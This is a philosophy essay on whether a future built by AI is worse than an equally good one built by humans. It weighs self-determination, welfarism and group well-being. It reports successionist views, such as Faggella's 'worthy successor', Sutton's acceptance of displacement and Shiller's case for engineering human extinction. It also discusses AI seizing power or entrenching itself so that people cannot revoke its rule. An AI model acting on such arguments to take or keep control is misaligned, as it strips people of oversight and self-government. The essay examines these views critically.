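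Some philosophers find this case too fantastic to judge. Lovett and Zuehl reply that the case resembles a rigid constitution, which lets the decisions of dead people bind the living. Niko Kolodny, who thinks democracy is valuable because it prevents social hierarchy, holds that rigid constitutions are bad only if they have bad effects. If he is right, a country that adopts the algorithm loses nothing of value.

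### Takers and makers

AI could take away some kinds of self-determination and leave others. McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, distinguishes three: statehood (having a state of one's own), internal control (effective control over the most important parts of the group's life) and democracy (a system in which every member can take part). Poland had statehood during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union dominated it. Haiti under the dictator François Duvalier had internal control without democracy. McMahan quotes a character in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians* who opposes Duvalier but, because "At least he's Haitian," might fight for him if the American marines came.

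McMahan thinks internal control is the core of self-determination. On that view, humanity would lose this core if AI made every important decision, even if parliaments still met, but would keep it under a human dictator. The fact that the dictator was human would be little comfort to his victims, though the matched futures exclude this case because they are equally just.

Stilz asks why control matters, starting with colonies, in *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015). If colonial rule was wrong only because it was cruel, people under a reformed colonial government would have had nothing to complain about. One French critic of forced labour wrote in 1934 that he wanted to purify colonization because he accepted that it was just in general. Stilz expects most people to disagree with him. She says citizens are "takers", who benefit from institutions, but also "makers", who want to decide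 together how to order their common life.

The right to vote doesn't fully satisfy the second interest. Suppose France had overthrown Muammar Qaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya and given every Libyan the same rights as a French citizen. Stilz thinks the Libyans would still have had a claim to their own state. A joint referendum of the French and the Libyans wouldn't have helped, because the French could have approved the annexation by themselves.

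Stilz holds that a state has a claim to rule people only if it protects their basic rights and they, by and large, freely affirm their cooperation in it. They cooperate by obeying the law, paying taxes and working with judges and officials, which lets them see the state as their own creation even if they didn't found it. American plantation owners overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. But when the islanders voted on statehood in the 1950s, 93 per cent were in favour, and Stilz thinks this kind of support removes any reason to restore independence.

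People in the AI-built future might similarly come to affirm institutions that they didn't build. But Stilz's citizens affirm something that they do themselves. If AI funded the government, ran the courts and enforced the laws without any help, people would have nothing to contribute. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government to a relationship with a life insurance company, and theirs would be similar, since an insurer's customers may be very satisfied without having made anything together.

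Lovett and Zuehl have a stricter account of what citizens make. They say people jointly author something when it results, in the normal way, from an intention they share. Two people might plan to paint their house blue. One will paint the front and back and the other the sides, and each will go ahead only if the other does. Both are authors of the colour, though neither controls it alone. Citizens can author laws in the same way. Lovett and Zuehl insist that the shared intention belongs to the individual citizens. They reject the idea of a group agent called "The People" because they find it mysterious how such an agent's autonomy would serve its members' interests.

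This makes their account more believable, but less useful for defending the human-built future. If self-government is good for each citizen as a form of autonomy, it is arguably part of welfare, which is already equal in the matched futures. Walzer, too, describes the destruction of a political community as a loss to its individual members. A defender of the human-built future needs a value that belongs to the group itself, or to nobody in particular. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, whom Lovett and Zuehl criticise, base democracy on a moral right that is irreducibly collective. But a right to self-determination may not be what the defender needs either.

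### Being ruled and having built

A group can have a right not to be ruled by outsiders even if there is no value in having built its own institutions. The right limits what outsiders may do, and the group can waive it. Stilz cites Lea Ypi's *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013) for the view that a fair political association requires agreement. In the AI-built future, people agreed by voting to hand over the work, so AI violated nobody's right by doing it. If that future still lacks something, it must be the value of people having built their own institutions.

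Japan shows that a people can have the right to self-determination while its self-authorship is in dispute. In February 1946 American occupation officials drafted a new constitution for the country in about a week. The Japanese parliament made some changes and adopted it. After the occupation ended in 1952, the Japanese could have changed the constitution, but they kept it unamended for more than seventy years. No foreign power was ruling them, yet some nationalists went on complaining that foreigners had written it. Their complaint is about authorship, and Stilz might answer that the Japanese made the constitution their own by living under it. Conversely, the Indian labourers who laid railways built a great deal, but they did so under British rule.

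The wrongness of colonial rule is therefore weaker evidence for the value of authorship than it first appears, because it may show only that AI must not govern people without their permission. A people that gladly accepts help has not been colonized, and we would need a further argument to show that its history would have been better without the help.

### Is humanity the right kind of group?

Even this right may not belong to humanity as a whole. McMahan argues that self-determination is an ideal only for groups whose members want to live together and have something important in common, such as a culture or a set of political ideals. Nobody thinks that left-handed people, yesterday's customers at a record store, or the combined citizens of Sweden and Japan should govern themselves as a group. Humanity has no single culture or set of political ideals, and few people seem eager to share a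 government with everyone else.

Walzer's argument would not extend easily to humanity. He wrote that the globe was not, "or not yet", an arena in which people could work out their rights together. He thought politics depends on shared history and something like friendship, which is hard to find even within a modern state. He also feared that a brutal global regime would leave its victims with nowhere to flee.

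Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say that humanity has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. But they describe a case in which humanity did act rather like a single agent. Scientists found that chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them without needing a world government, and the layer gradually began to recover.

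On Stilz's account, individuals become a people by cooperating through institutions and coming to affirm that cooperation, so a people doesn't exist before its institutions. Three more centuries of joint work on diseases and the climate might therefore turn humanity into a people. The political theorist David Miller objects that accounts like hers tend to become either nationalist, if they identify a people by its culture, or voluntarist, if they require its members to affirm their regime. Humanity wouldn't count as a people on a nationalist account, and on a voluntarist one it would count only for as long as enough people felt that they belonged to it.

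McMahan allows a weaker ideal of self-determination for groups with little in common. He imagines two peoples, the Alphas and the Betas, fighting for control of a country. They share no values, but they will have to live under the same institutions after the war, so there is some reason for them, rather than outsiders, to choose those institutions. Humanity has at least this much unity, since everyone will have to live with whatever AI does. But McMahan thinks the combined population has a much weaker claim to self-determination than the Alphas or the Betas alone. He also says the distinction between domestic and foreign rulers matters less when a group is less united. This could apply to humanity too, since a farmer in Peru may feel that an official in Beijing is nearly as foreign as an AI.

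So the political case may support the self-determination of nations more than that of humanity. Norway and Kenya could each govern themselves well even if nobody planned the world history that resulted. This also complicates the vote to hand over the work. If everyone votes together and the proposal passes although most Kenyans oppose it, the rest of the world has done to Kenya what the French would have done to Libya. For the consent to be convincing, each people would have to give it separately.

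### Unplanned history and excluded people

Even if humanity is a suitable group for self-determination, it may never have determined much. Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Nobody designed the English language, for example, and no assembly decided that there should be cities. If authorship requires a shared intention, humanity has authored little of its history, and a worldwide vote to let AI take over would be one of its most deliberate acts.

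The defender can answer that people may author the general character of something without authoring the details. Lovett and Zuehl give the example of Britain's National Health Service. Citizens may disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on it, but if they all intend it to exist, they can be joint authors of its existence. Campaigners against slavery likewise disagreed about how quickly to end it and whether to compensate the owners, but they all intended to end it. So people have jointly authored parts of history, even if not the whole. The human-built future will contain more of this authorship than the past only if its people decide more things together, rather than letting markets and rivalries determine its direction.

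Another objection is that most people have had no share in these decisions. No country let women vote in national elections until New Zealand did in 1893. Humanity built the pyramids only in the sense that some humans made others build them. Lovett and Zuehl deny that these forced labourers were joint authors of the pyramids, because anyone who tried to organise the others to build something else, or to go home, would have been executed. Walzer says that slaves don't participate in any process of self-determination.

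Modern voters may not author very much either. Many political scientists believe that most citizens know little about politics, reason badly about it and are easily swayed. Lovett (2020) argues that if this is true, citizens miss out on the autonomy that democracy could give them, because they can't foresee the results of their choices and are too easily influenced by others.

These facts make it hard to claim that AI would take away control that everyone has long had. But they support sharing power and educating voters more than they support handing power to AI. The women who campaigned in New Zealand wanted to join the electorate rather than abolish parliament. AI might even help educate voters by giving each of them a patient tutor.

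The size of humanity doesn't rule out shared authorship either. Lovett and Zuehl argue that having one vote in 300 million doesn't reduce a person's authorship to almost nothing, because authorship depends on how much the shared intention influences the result, and sharing that intention with millions of people doesn't weaken it. The same reasoning would apply to eight billion people. But larger groups tend to disagree more, and on this account people who lose a vote are not authors of that decision.

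### When AI resembles a foreign ruler

Colonial rulers belonged to another people, usually served their own country's interests and often treated their subjects as inferior. The AI in the matched futures differs in all these ways, and it learned most of what it knows from humans. It may not even be capable of ruling, since Lovett and Zuehl suggest that only agents can coerce people, so a mere algorithm can't. Whether AI resembles a foreign ruler therefore depends less on where it came from than on what people can still do about its decisions.

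An AI that seized power would resemble a conqueror. If people voted to put an AI in charge but could never reverse the vote, this would be more like the rigid constitution, because one generation's choice would bind all later ones. Lovett and Zuehl describe an arrangement in between, which may have existed in some small societies, where the elders make all the important decisions but would lose power if the community turned against them. The members are authors of the fact that the elders rule, but not of what the elders decide. People who could dismiss an AI government but not influence its policies would be in the same position as those members.

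People might instead set the AI's goals and change them when they don't like the results, much as a parliament directs a civil service. They would then have internal control in McMahan's sense, and the comparison with a foreign ruler would no longer fit. They would have handed most of the difficult work to the AI, but few people think a country loses its self-determination when it hires foreign engineers to build its bridges.

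An AI could meet one of Tom Davidson's standards for a good decision, doing what people would have wanted, without giving them the same control. Lovett and Zuehl consider a similar defence of choosing legislators by lottery, which is that such legislators might study each issue carefully and pass the laws everyone would support if better informed. Lovett and Zuehl answer that a law expresses people's will only if their actual will helped to cause it. By this test, an AI that guessed humanity's wishes perfectly but never asked would leave humanity with no authorship.

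They also doubt that people are authors of a result if a third party constantly arranges the world so that their shared intentions come true. Someone could apply this doubt even to an obedient AI that ends malaria as soon as a world assembly asks. But voters have always left the details to others. Lovett and Zuehl suggest that Americans who elected Franklin Roosevelt to get a public pension system would be joint authors of Social Security, though officials wrote the law and ran the offices. If that counts as authorship, directing an AI seems to count too.

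Any power to revise or revoke the AI's decisions has to be real. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party, but where a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. The voters get the government they chose, yet Lovett and Zuehl think their authorship is impaired because they couldn't have had the other one. An AI that would overrule certain votes could impair authorship in the same way, even if it never had to act. How much it did so would depend on which votes it would overrule. Lovett and Zuehl judge people's choices by how many decent and varied options they have, so an AI that would only stop people from starting a nuclear war might impair their authorship very little, because hardly anyone thinks that option is decent.

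People could also lose the power to revoke AI rule without anyone taking it from them. After two centuries of AI government, perhaps no human would know how to run a hospital or a power grid, and voters could dismiss the AI only by accepting blackouts and untreated illness. Lovett and Zuehl say that someone who must either become an engineer or be shot has little authorship of the decision to become an engineer. Voters in this position would have little more authorship of the decision to keep the AI. So even people who care only about choosing humanity's direction may have to keep doing some of the difficult work, because otherwise they could not choose differently without losing essential services.

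## The view that it does not matter who built the future

The arguments for authorship so far all rest on the premise that something besides how well people live can make a history better. Welfarists deny this. They think only individual well-being makes one outcome better than another, so two futures in which people live equally well must be equally good, whoever built them. Other people doubt the value of human authorship without being welfarists. Some care a great deal about agency, but only in individual lives, and some would be glad for AI to make history in our place.

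### The argument from equal welfare

Welfarists sometimes argue that nobody could complain about an AI-built future if everyone in it lived as well as people in the human-built one. This argument is weak because it would also excuse a much worse future. The two futures would soon contain different people, so nobody born in the AI-built one could say that AI had made them worse off, even if their life was much harder than lives in the human-built one, as long as it was worth living.

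The welfarist does better to ignore who the people are and compare how well they live. Suppose each future contains ten billion people, each with a well-being of 8. The argument then goes:

1. Only the well-being of individuals makes one future better than another.
2. Individuals fare equally well in the matched futures.
3. So neither future is better.
4. People have a reason to prefer one future for its own sake only if it is better.
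5. So nobody has a reason to prefer the human-built future for its own sake.

Most defenders of authorship have to deny premise 1. They include Knutzen, perfectionists who think excellence is good even if it benefits nobody, and anyone who thinks a well-connected history is good without being good for someone. They also include people who think a group can fare well or badly in a way that doesn't reduce to the well-being of its members.

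Like Lovett and Zuehl, those who treat self-government as part of each citizen's own good can accept premise 1. But they would have to deny premise 2 by arguing that nothing could make up for losing a share in self-government. That is hard to believe, since people often move to countries where they can't vote in order to earn more or live near their families.

Someone loyal to humanity can accept everything up to step 3 and deny premise 4, just as a football fan can want her team to win without thinking the world would be better if it did.

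A welfarist can argue for premise 1 by pointing out that if authorship has any value of its own, it should be worth some loss of well-being, however small. In that case, somebody should put up with at least one headache that AI could have prevented, so that humans can discover the painkiller themselves. It seems harsh to ask this of anyone for the sake of something that benefits nobody. A defender of authorship could reply that it only breaks ties, but then it would hardly ever matter, because real choices almost never involve exact ties.

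In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a similar case about political power. The blogger argues that on several plausible views, what matters about a society's decisions is how good they are, not who makes them. We let representatives decide most things, we don't let children vote, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. These examples show that people will give up their say in many decisions, but none is much like a permanent transfer of control, because voters can dismiss their representatives, children grow up, and patients can refuse a treatment.

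Bentham's Bulldog also argues that most future minds may be digital, and that if AI took their interests more seriously than humans would, billions of them might benefit for every human who lost influence. This could be a good reason to hand power to AI, but it depends on AI making better decisions than humans. Someone could accept this argument and still think it would be better for humans to build the future if they could do it as well as AI.

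### Does welfarism assume what is in dispute?

Anyone who thinks authorship matters for its own sake already thinks that something besides well-being matters. Premise 1 gives them no reason to change their mind, because it is just the opposite of their view. The premise may still be true, but the welfarist needs to support it with cases that have nothing to do with authorship.

Some of those cases count against it. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross imagined two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, virtuous people are happy and vicious people are miserable. In the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better, though it contains no more happiness. A welfarist can reply that rewarding virtue usually encourages it, and that people can't set this association aside even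 when they know it makes no difference in Ross's worlds.

If Ross is right, premise 1 is false, and the welfarist can't rule out the value of authorship in advance. But refuting welfarism doesn't show that authorship matters. A sceptic could add desert to the list of things that matter, point out that people in the matched futures are equally deserving, and still conclude that neither future is better.

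### Agency in individual lives

Suppose AI gives everyone a contented life by choosing their spouses, jobs and friends for them. Someone who thinks well-being consists only of contentment would have no objection. An individualist would object, because she thinks it matters that people direct their own lives. But she sees no further value in humanity directing its history. She would think nothing was missing if AI cured the diseases, ran the power grid and drafted the constitution, as long as people remained free to raise children, start choirs or become Buddhists.

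Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, said something similar in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton pointed out that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states. He suggested that people's control over their own lives, goals and families counterbalances their limited control over humanity's long-term future. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, because other people want something different and this will lead to conflict.

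The individualist can argue that valuing collective authorship separately counts the same thing twice. A company's payroll is the sum of its employees' wages, so the employees don't earn it on top of their wages. Similarly, once we have counted the value of what each scientist and reformer did with their life, collective authorship may add nothing more.

One problem with this view is that some people's projects are about where society is going. A woman may want to spend her life helping her country reach a fairer constitution. If AI has already written the fairest one possible, she can still campaign, but there is no fairer constitution left to campaign for. The individualist can answer that no one ever has every project available. Nobody since 1953 has been able to make the first ascent of Everest, yet climbers still live good lives. But AI might close off a whole class of projects, those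 in which ordinary people help decide what their civilization does next.

The size of this loss would depend on how many people have such projects and how much their efforts achieve. But it would be a loss to individuals, and the matched futures compensate for such losses. To identify any further loss, the defender has to reject the comparison with a payroll. People's efforts can fit together, like the lemmas that combine into a great theorem, while wages only add up. An individualist may see no value in this beyond the theorem and the mathematicians' good lives, and it is hard to think of an argument that would change her mind.

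Private freedom would not satisfy Teslo, whose *Handing over humanity* (2026) criticises "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI. Teslo's main example is the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks what part most people's consent would play, and how people would remain useful to one another. An individualist can share these worries. But Teslo also minds that the direction of civilization would no longer be "ours to decide", and an individualist has no reason to mind this if everyone can still direct their own life.

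### Handing history to a successor

Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over from humanity as the maker of history. They can agree that authorship matters and deny only that the authors have to be human. Many also accept that humans might disappear, which doesn't happen in either of the matched futures.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has promoted the idea of a "worthy successor". In 2025 he gathered about a hundred people at a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge to discuss it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a second symposium, in New York that September. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably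 the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

On the page for his podcast episode *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, Faggella describes the successors as intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". But being better at something doesn't normally entitle anyone to take it over. A great novelist has no claim to finish your diary, even if she would write it much better. Faggella could reply that the future is more like surgery, where the surgeon's skill matters far more than whether she is a relative. That is a strong reason to choose the better surgeon, but it gives no reason to prefer either one when both are equally good, as humans and AI are in the matched futures.

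Sutton told Patel that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

- Humanity has no government or consensus that decides how the world should run.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first reason matters because a united humanity might decide to stop. Even if all four reasons are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it will be good. Sutton said that some possible outcomes are bad and that any change should be voluntary. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes earlier remarks in which he said that AI might "displace us from existence" and that we shouldn't resist.

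Sutton has another reason for welcoming succession. From the point of view of the universe, he sees dust forming stars, stars making planets, planets giving rise to life, and living things now creating designed intelligence. He thinks people should be proud of their part in this. But pride in bringing something about makes sense only if it matters who brought it about. If a lightning strike had produced the same AI systems by accident, Sutton would presumably see less reason for pride. So he seems to value human authorship, at least of this one step. Ginevra Lily Davis, whom Teslo quotes, goes further, suggesting that creating our successors might be what humanity is for. A defender of the human-built future could ask why humans should stop after making one great thing if making it is so valuable.

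Derek Shiller's *In Defence of Artificial Replacement* (2017) defends successionism on grounds of welfare rather than pride. Shiller argues that artificial beings could live significantly better lives than humans, and that we should therefore "engineer the extinction of the human race" and use the resources to create and sustain such beings. His argument gives no reason to replace humans if the artificial lives would only be as good as ours.

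Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, are much more cautious. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it, and they consider an AI successor only when humanity is on the brink of extinction. But they base this value on humans being sentient, conscious and rational, so an AI that became all three would seem to have the same value.

### Could AI descendants count as humanity?

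Sutton said that we can choose to regard AI systems as part of humanity and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. If they are part of humanity, then a future they build is one that humanity builds.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns shows that philosophers use the word "humanity" in very different ways. The simplest definition is all living human beings, but she doubts that this is what people want to preserve. A catastrophe might leave only one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population, or a virus might take away everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive in both cases, but humanity would seem to be over.

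Perhaps humanity is defined by what humans can do. Nick Bostrom defines it as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosopher Toby Ord says his use of the word should include any new kinds of moral agents humans create. On Bostrom's definition, humanity builds both of the matched futures, so the disagreement about them disappears.

But a new definition can't settle what people should care about. If a school redefined "pupils" to include its computers, parents who had wanted the pupils to write their own essays would still want the children to write them.

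Finneron-Burns's own definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. If AI replaced us, humanity would be extinct, and on her account this would be no better than if no intelligent life had continued. She accepts that anyone who holds this view has to explain why bodies matter, and answers that they matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. The definition therefore depends on our partiality towards humans and can't be used to justify that partiality.

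It also fits authorship badly. Finneron-Burns thinks that humanity would have ended if a totalitarian world government made everyone's life wretched. But if people spent a century overthrowing that government, it would be strange to say that humanity had no part in the overthrow. It is also doubtful that authorship requires a body. Bostrom describes an upload as a mind transferred from a brain to a computer, with its memories, skills and values intact. A physicist who uploaded herself halfway through a proof and finished it afterwards would probably regard the whole proof as her own work.

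The kind of successor people have in mind therefore matters. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term hides a dispute between people who want newly created AI systems to displace us and people who want to become digital beings themselves. Torres opposes both and expects either to end in the extinction of our species. But uploaded people might remember starting humanity's projects and still intend to finish them, while a newly created AI could at most take over projects that others began.

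### Partiality towards humans

The best reply to successionists may be that humans are entitled to take their own side. Bernard Williams defended this kind of partiality in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He denied that the universe has a point of view. He argued that things matter to people and other creatures but not to the universe, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. If he is right, Sutton can't ask us to set aside being human and judge our replacement from the universe's point of view.

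Williams imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who learn all about us and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. Some humans are persuaded and want to help. Williams thought the right question to ask these people was "Which side are you on?", and that humans could ask it without first proving the aliens wrong about how much better things would be without us.

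Critics compare loyalty to one's species with racism. Williams answered that racists usually look for further reasons, such as a supposed difference in intelligence, whereas people treat "she is a human being" as a reason that needs no support. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the reason is good, since people can also be unreflective about their prejudices. A better answer may be that partiality has limits. Parents may spend more on their own child's education than on a stranger's, but they may not steal the stranger's school fees. Similarly, humans might be entitled to prefer their own future without being entitled to mistreat conscious AI systems. Patel told Sutton that kinship isn't enough to justify handing over power either, because the Nazis were human too.

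In the matched futures, however, nobody removes anyone. People flourish in both, so someone who only wants humans to do well has no reason to prefer either. Williams's argument gives a reason only to people who also want humans to do things themselves. They can say that this wish is a natural part of loyalty, as when a football fan prefers goals scored by her own players to own goals by the other team. Psychologists may be able to explain why people feel this way, but that would not show whether the feeling is reasonable.

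Partiality can also be towards a tradition, such as physics or the common law, and this kind favours humans less clearly. Families sometimes choose outsiders to continue what they have built. Osamu Suzuki, who ran the Japanese car company Suzuki for decades, was born Osamu Matsuda and took the family's name when he married the founder's granddaughter. People who love physics might likewise accept an AI as an heir if it had learned physics from humans and wanted to continue it. But they would need some reason beyond its skill to believe that it cared about the subject.

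## Whether a civilization can have a good that no individual experiences

People who take humanity's side can want humans to build the future without thinking that anything would be better if they did. Most defenders of authorship go further. They think something good would be missing from an AI-built future even if nobody in it felt the lack. This could mean three different things:

- **The impersonal claim.** The human-built history is better, but not better for anyone.
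- **The group claim.** It is better for humanity, much as bankruptcy is bad for a company and not only for its staff.
- **The unfelt-benefit claim.** It is better for individual people in a way they don't feel, much as it may be bad for a man that his friends secretly despise him.

Someone who says "we would lose something if AI finished science" could mean any of these three claims, and each needs a different defence. The impersonal claim requires that something can be good without benefiting anyone. The group claim requires that humanity itself can fare well or badly. The unfelt-benefit claim requires only that a person's life can go better or worse without any change in their experience. This last claim is the easiest to believe, but it helps the defender least.

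### Benefits that people don't feel

According to the experience requirement, something is good or bad for a being only if it affects that being's experience. On this view, a man with false friends is no worse off than a man with true ones, provided he never finds out. Takahashi (2026) notes in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* that most philosophers of well-being reject this requirement.

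A group's success might also benefit its members in a way they do not feel. Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, considers a cross-country race in which each college team has seven runners but only the fastest five affect its score. Arkansas beats Brigham Young University, and the two teams' sixth runners finish in the same time. Brigham Young's sixth runner grew up in Arkansas and has always supported its team, so the result pleases her as much as it pleases Arkansas's sixth runner. Wiland still finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner benefits from the victory in a way the other doesn't, because she is part of the team that won.

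Wiland calls this top-down dependence, meaning that a member's life goes better because her group is doing well, and not merely because she wants it to or enjoys it. A sceptic could answer that the Arkansas runner's championship win is a fact about her own career, so there is no need to mention the team's well-being.

Wiland suggests that a group's success, such as a department's, might still benefit only the members who care about it, even if their caring isn't what makes it a benefit. Similarly, an excellent espresso machine does nothing for a person who is being tortured, but the absence of torture isn't what makes the machine good.

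Humanity might be like the Arkansas team. Perhaps a shopkeeper who was never at risk of smallpox had a slightly better life because humans eradicated it. But this benefit would be part of her welfare, so it can't make the human-built future better than its match.

The defender could instead compare two futures in which only people's experiences are equal. The human-built future might then be better for everyone in it. But a welfarist could agree, since welfarists don't have to accept the experience requirement, and they would no longer be arguing about whether anything besides individual well-being matters.

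### Four views of a group's well-being

Economists tend to assume that a society's welfare is some mathematical function of its members' welfare. Wiland calls this the reductive view and doubts that the obvious functions work. Adding up the members' well-being leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging has trouble with an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, given here with numbers added. In one group, 100 people each have a well-being of 5. In another, 99 people each have 1 and George has 600. The second group's average is almost 7, but it is hard to believe that this group is doing better.

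A cleverer formula might avoid both problems, but it would still score the matched futures equally. Wiland describes three alternatives:

- **Eliminativism.** Groups can't do well or badly, and talk of their welfare is shorthand for talk about individuals. This is plausible for a crowd waiting for a Walmart to open.
- **The independent view.** A group's well-being doesn't depend on its members' well-being at all. A company might do well just by making a lot of widgets, whether or not its workers are happy.
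- **Partialism.** A group's well-being depends partly on its members' well-being and partly on something else, such as success in its mission.

If eliminativism is true, there is no group good for the claim to describe. The independent view allows authorship to be part of humanity's good, but it also implies that humanity could flourish by finishing science while every human was miserable. Partialism suits a defender of collective self-authorship best, because it allows humanity to do better by achieving things itself while its members' welfare still counts.

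Wiland shows that partialism can be combined with top-down dependence without the absurd result that benefits grow for ever. A scholar's discovery may be good for her, therefore for her department, and therefore for her again, but each round can add less than the one before. Suppose a tenth of the department's well-being depends on hers, and a tenth of hers depends on the department's. If her discovery raises her well-being from 50 to 60, the department's rises from 500 to 510, which adds only about 0.1 to hers, and later rounds add even less. Wiland thinks such mutual dependence is most likely in families, unions and other groups that exist to look after their members and whose members identify with them. Humanity doesn't exist to look after anyone, though some people do identify with it.

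### Does well-being require consciousness?

Wiland thinks different views may be right for different kinds of group. Many philosophers would choose eliminativism for all groups because they accept the consciousness requirement. They usually say that something has well-being only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, meaning there can be something it is like to be that thing. Lovett and Stefan Riedener have argued that organizations have no welfare because they aren't conscious. Lovett and Zuehl also reject the idea of a group agent called "The People".

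The claim that only conscious beings can have welfare differs from the experience requirement because it concerns who can have welfare, not what welfare consists of. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that one can accept this claim while denying that everything good for conscious beings involves experience. Lee compares welfare to weight. An object has mass whether or not gravity acts on it, but it has weight only if gravity does. Similarly, a company might have desires and satisfy them, but only a conscious being would be better off for satisfying its desires. So the man with false friends may refute the experience requirement, but his case doesn't support the claim that a group can have welfare of its own, since he is conscious.

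Takahashi replies that most theories of well-being support the view that groups can have it. If well-being consists of getting what one wants, a charity that aims to reduce poverty seems capable of well-being. If well-being includes achievement, groups can have that too. People also talk as if a company's good were separate from its members' good. If a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason, all its employees and shareholders may be better off while the company itself is worse off.

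Takahashi also offers a counterexample to the consciousness requirement. A car accident at age five leaves Ian in a vegetative state, without even the capacity for consciousness. He recovers after thirty years, but five years later another accident puts him back in that state for thirty more. He then recovers and lives five more years. It makes sense to say that Ian had an unfortunate life. But he lacked the capacity for consciousness for sixty of his seventy-five years, so it isn't clear that he meets the requirement when his life is considered as a whole.

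Takahashi therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that a thing has well-being only if it has the capacity for consciousness or has a part that has well-being. Ian meets this requirement because he has conscious periods, and a company meets it because of its employees, but apples and chairs still do not.

The step from Ian to a company is the doubtful one. A defender of the original requirement could say that a thing must have the capacity at some time during its existence, as Ian did for fifteen years and a company never does. Takahashi asks why fifteen years of consciousness should entitle us to judge all seventy-five years. One answer is that the conscious boy and the unconscious man are the same person, whereas no employee is the same thing as the company.

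Lee finds "either this or that" requirements unsatisfying unless someone can explain what the two options have in common. Takahashi suggests that in both cases the thing contains the capacity for consciousness, and that it may have well-being because of its parts, much as an apple is red because its skin is. But a whole doesn't always share the properties of its parts, since one sturdy wall doesn't make a house sturdy. Takahashi accepts this, and claims only that the weaker requirement is necessary for a group to have well-being, not that it is sufficient.

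Lee also points out how odd it is to ask whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. It sounds much less odd to ask whether humanity is doing better than it was in 1300, but most people would answer by thinking about how individuals lived then and now. Gwen Bradford, by contrast, thinks philosophers have accepted the requirement that a welfare subject be conscious without a compelling reason. *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity* (Bradford 2023) calls insisting on it "consciousist".

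### From companies to a species

Even if companies have well-being, humanity may not. Takahashi argues only that organized groups have well-being, meaning groups with some internal structure and some way of making decisions, and takes no position on other groups. Humanity meets the weaker requirement because it has people as parts, but an ecosystem with animals in it meets it too. The argument that charities have well-being because they have goals doesn't obviously extend to a species that has rarely adopted a goal as a whole.

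Other theories of group well-being also fit humanity badly. In *How Group Lives Go Well*, Beverley and Hurley (2025) hold that a group does well by performing its function, which helps explain why the group exists. A hiring committee, for example, exists to choose job candidates. They think a group without a function would be hard to tell apart from a mere collection of people. Kant could have said humanity's function was to develop reason, because he believed that nature has purposes. Without that belief, it is hard to see what humanity's function would be.

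Patterson (2025), in *The Good Life & Group Agents*, comes closest to making self-authorship a good for the group itself. On Patterson's theory, a group agent's good involves its capacity to realize its narrative self-identity through autonomous action. If humanity were such an agent, losing control of its history would harm it directly, however well its members lived. But humanity may not be a group agent. Wiland doubts that organization matters so much, and suggests that a group's well-being may depend more on its aims. For example, Wiland thinks the chess players in Washington Square Park may do well or badly as a group, even though they are hardly organized.

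An animal species is the nearest case to humanity that philosophers have discussed, because it has no plans or leaders. *The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* (Rice 2025) describes two obvious ways to benefit a species. One is to help it survive and function as a species, and the other is to promote the total welfare of its members. Rice defends a third account, in which the group well-being of a species is a common good. This good consists of what benefits the animals, taken together, as members of the species. It includes their welfare to the extent that this welfare depends on features of the species, such as its social organization, and it includes those features to the extent that they support the animals' welfare.

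Suppose one population of wolves hunts in packs, and another, equally healthy and contented, eats meat that keepers bring. The hunting wolves' welfare draws on how wolves live together, while the fed wolves' welfare depends mostly on the keepers. If only the hunting wolves' welfare counts towards the common good of wolves, the hunting population has more of that common good, though no individual wolf is better off. The human-built future might be better for humanity in the same way.

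This is the most promising version of the group claim, because it doesn't require humanity to have a mind or a decision procedure. But a sceptic will say that we have only described where the wolves' welfare comes from. Rice treats group well-being as a distinct value alongside the good of individuals, so a defender would still have to persuade us that a wolf's meal adds more value to the world when other wolves helped to catch it.

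### A beautiful world that nobody sees

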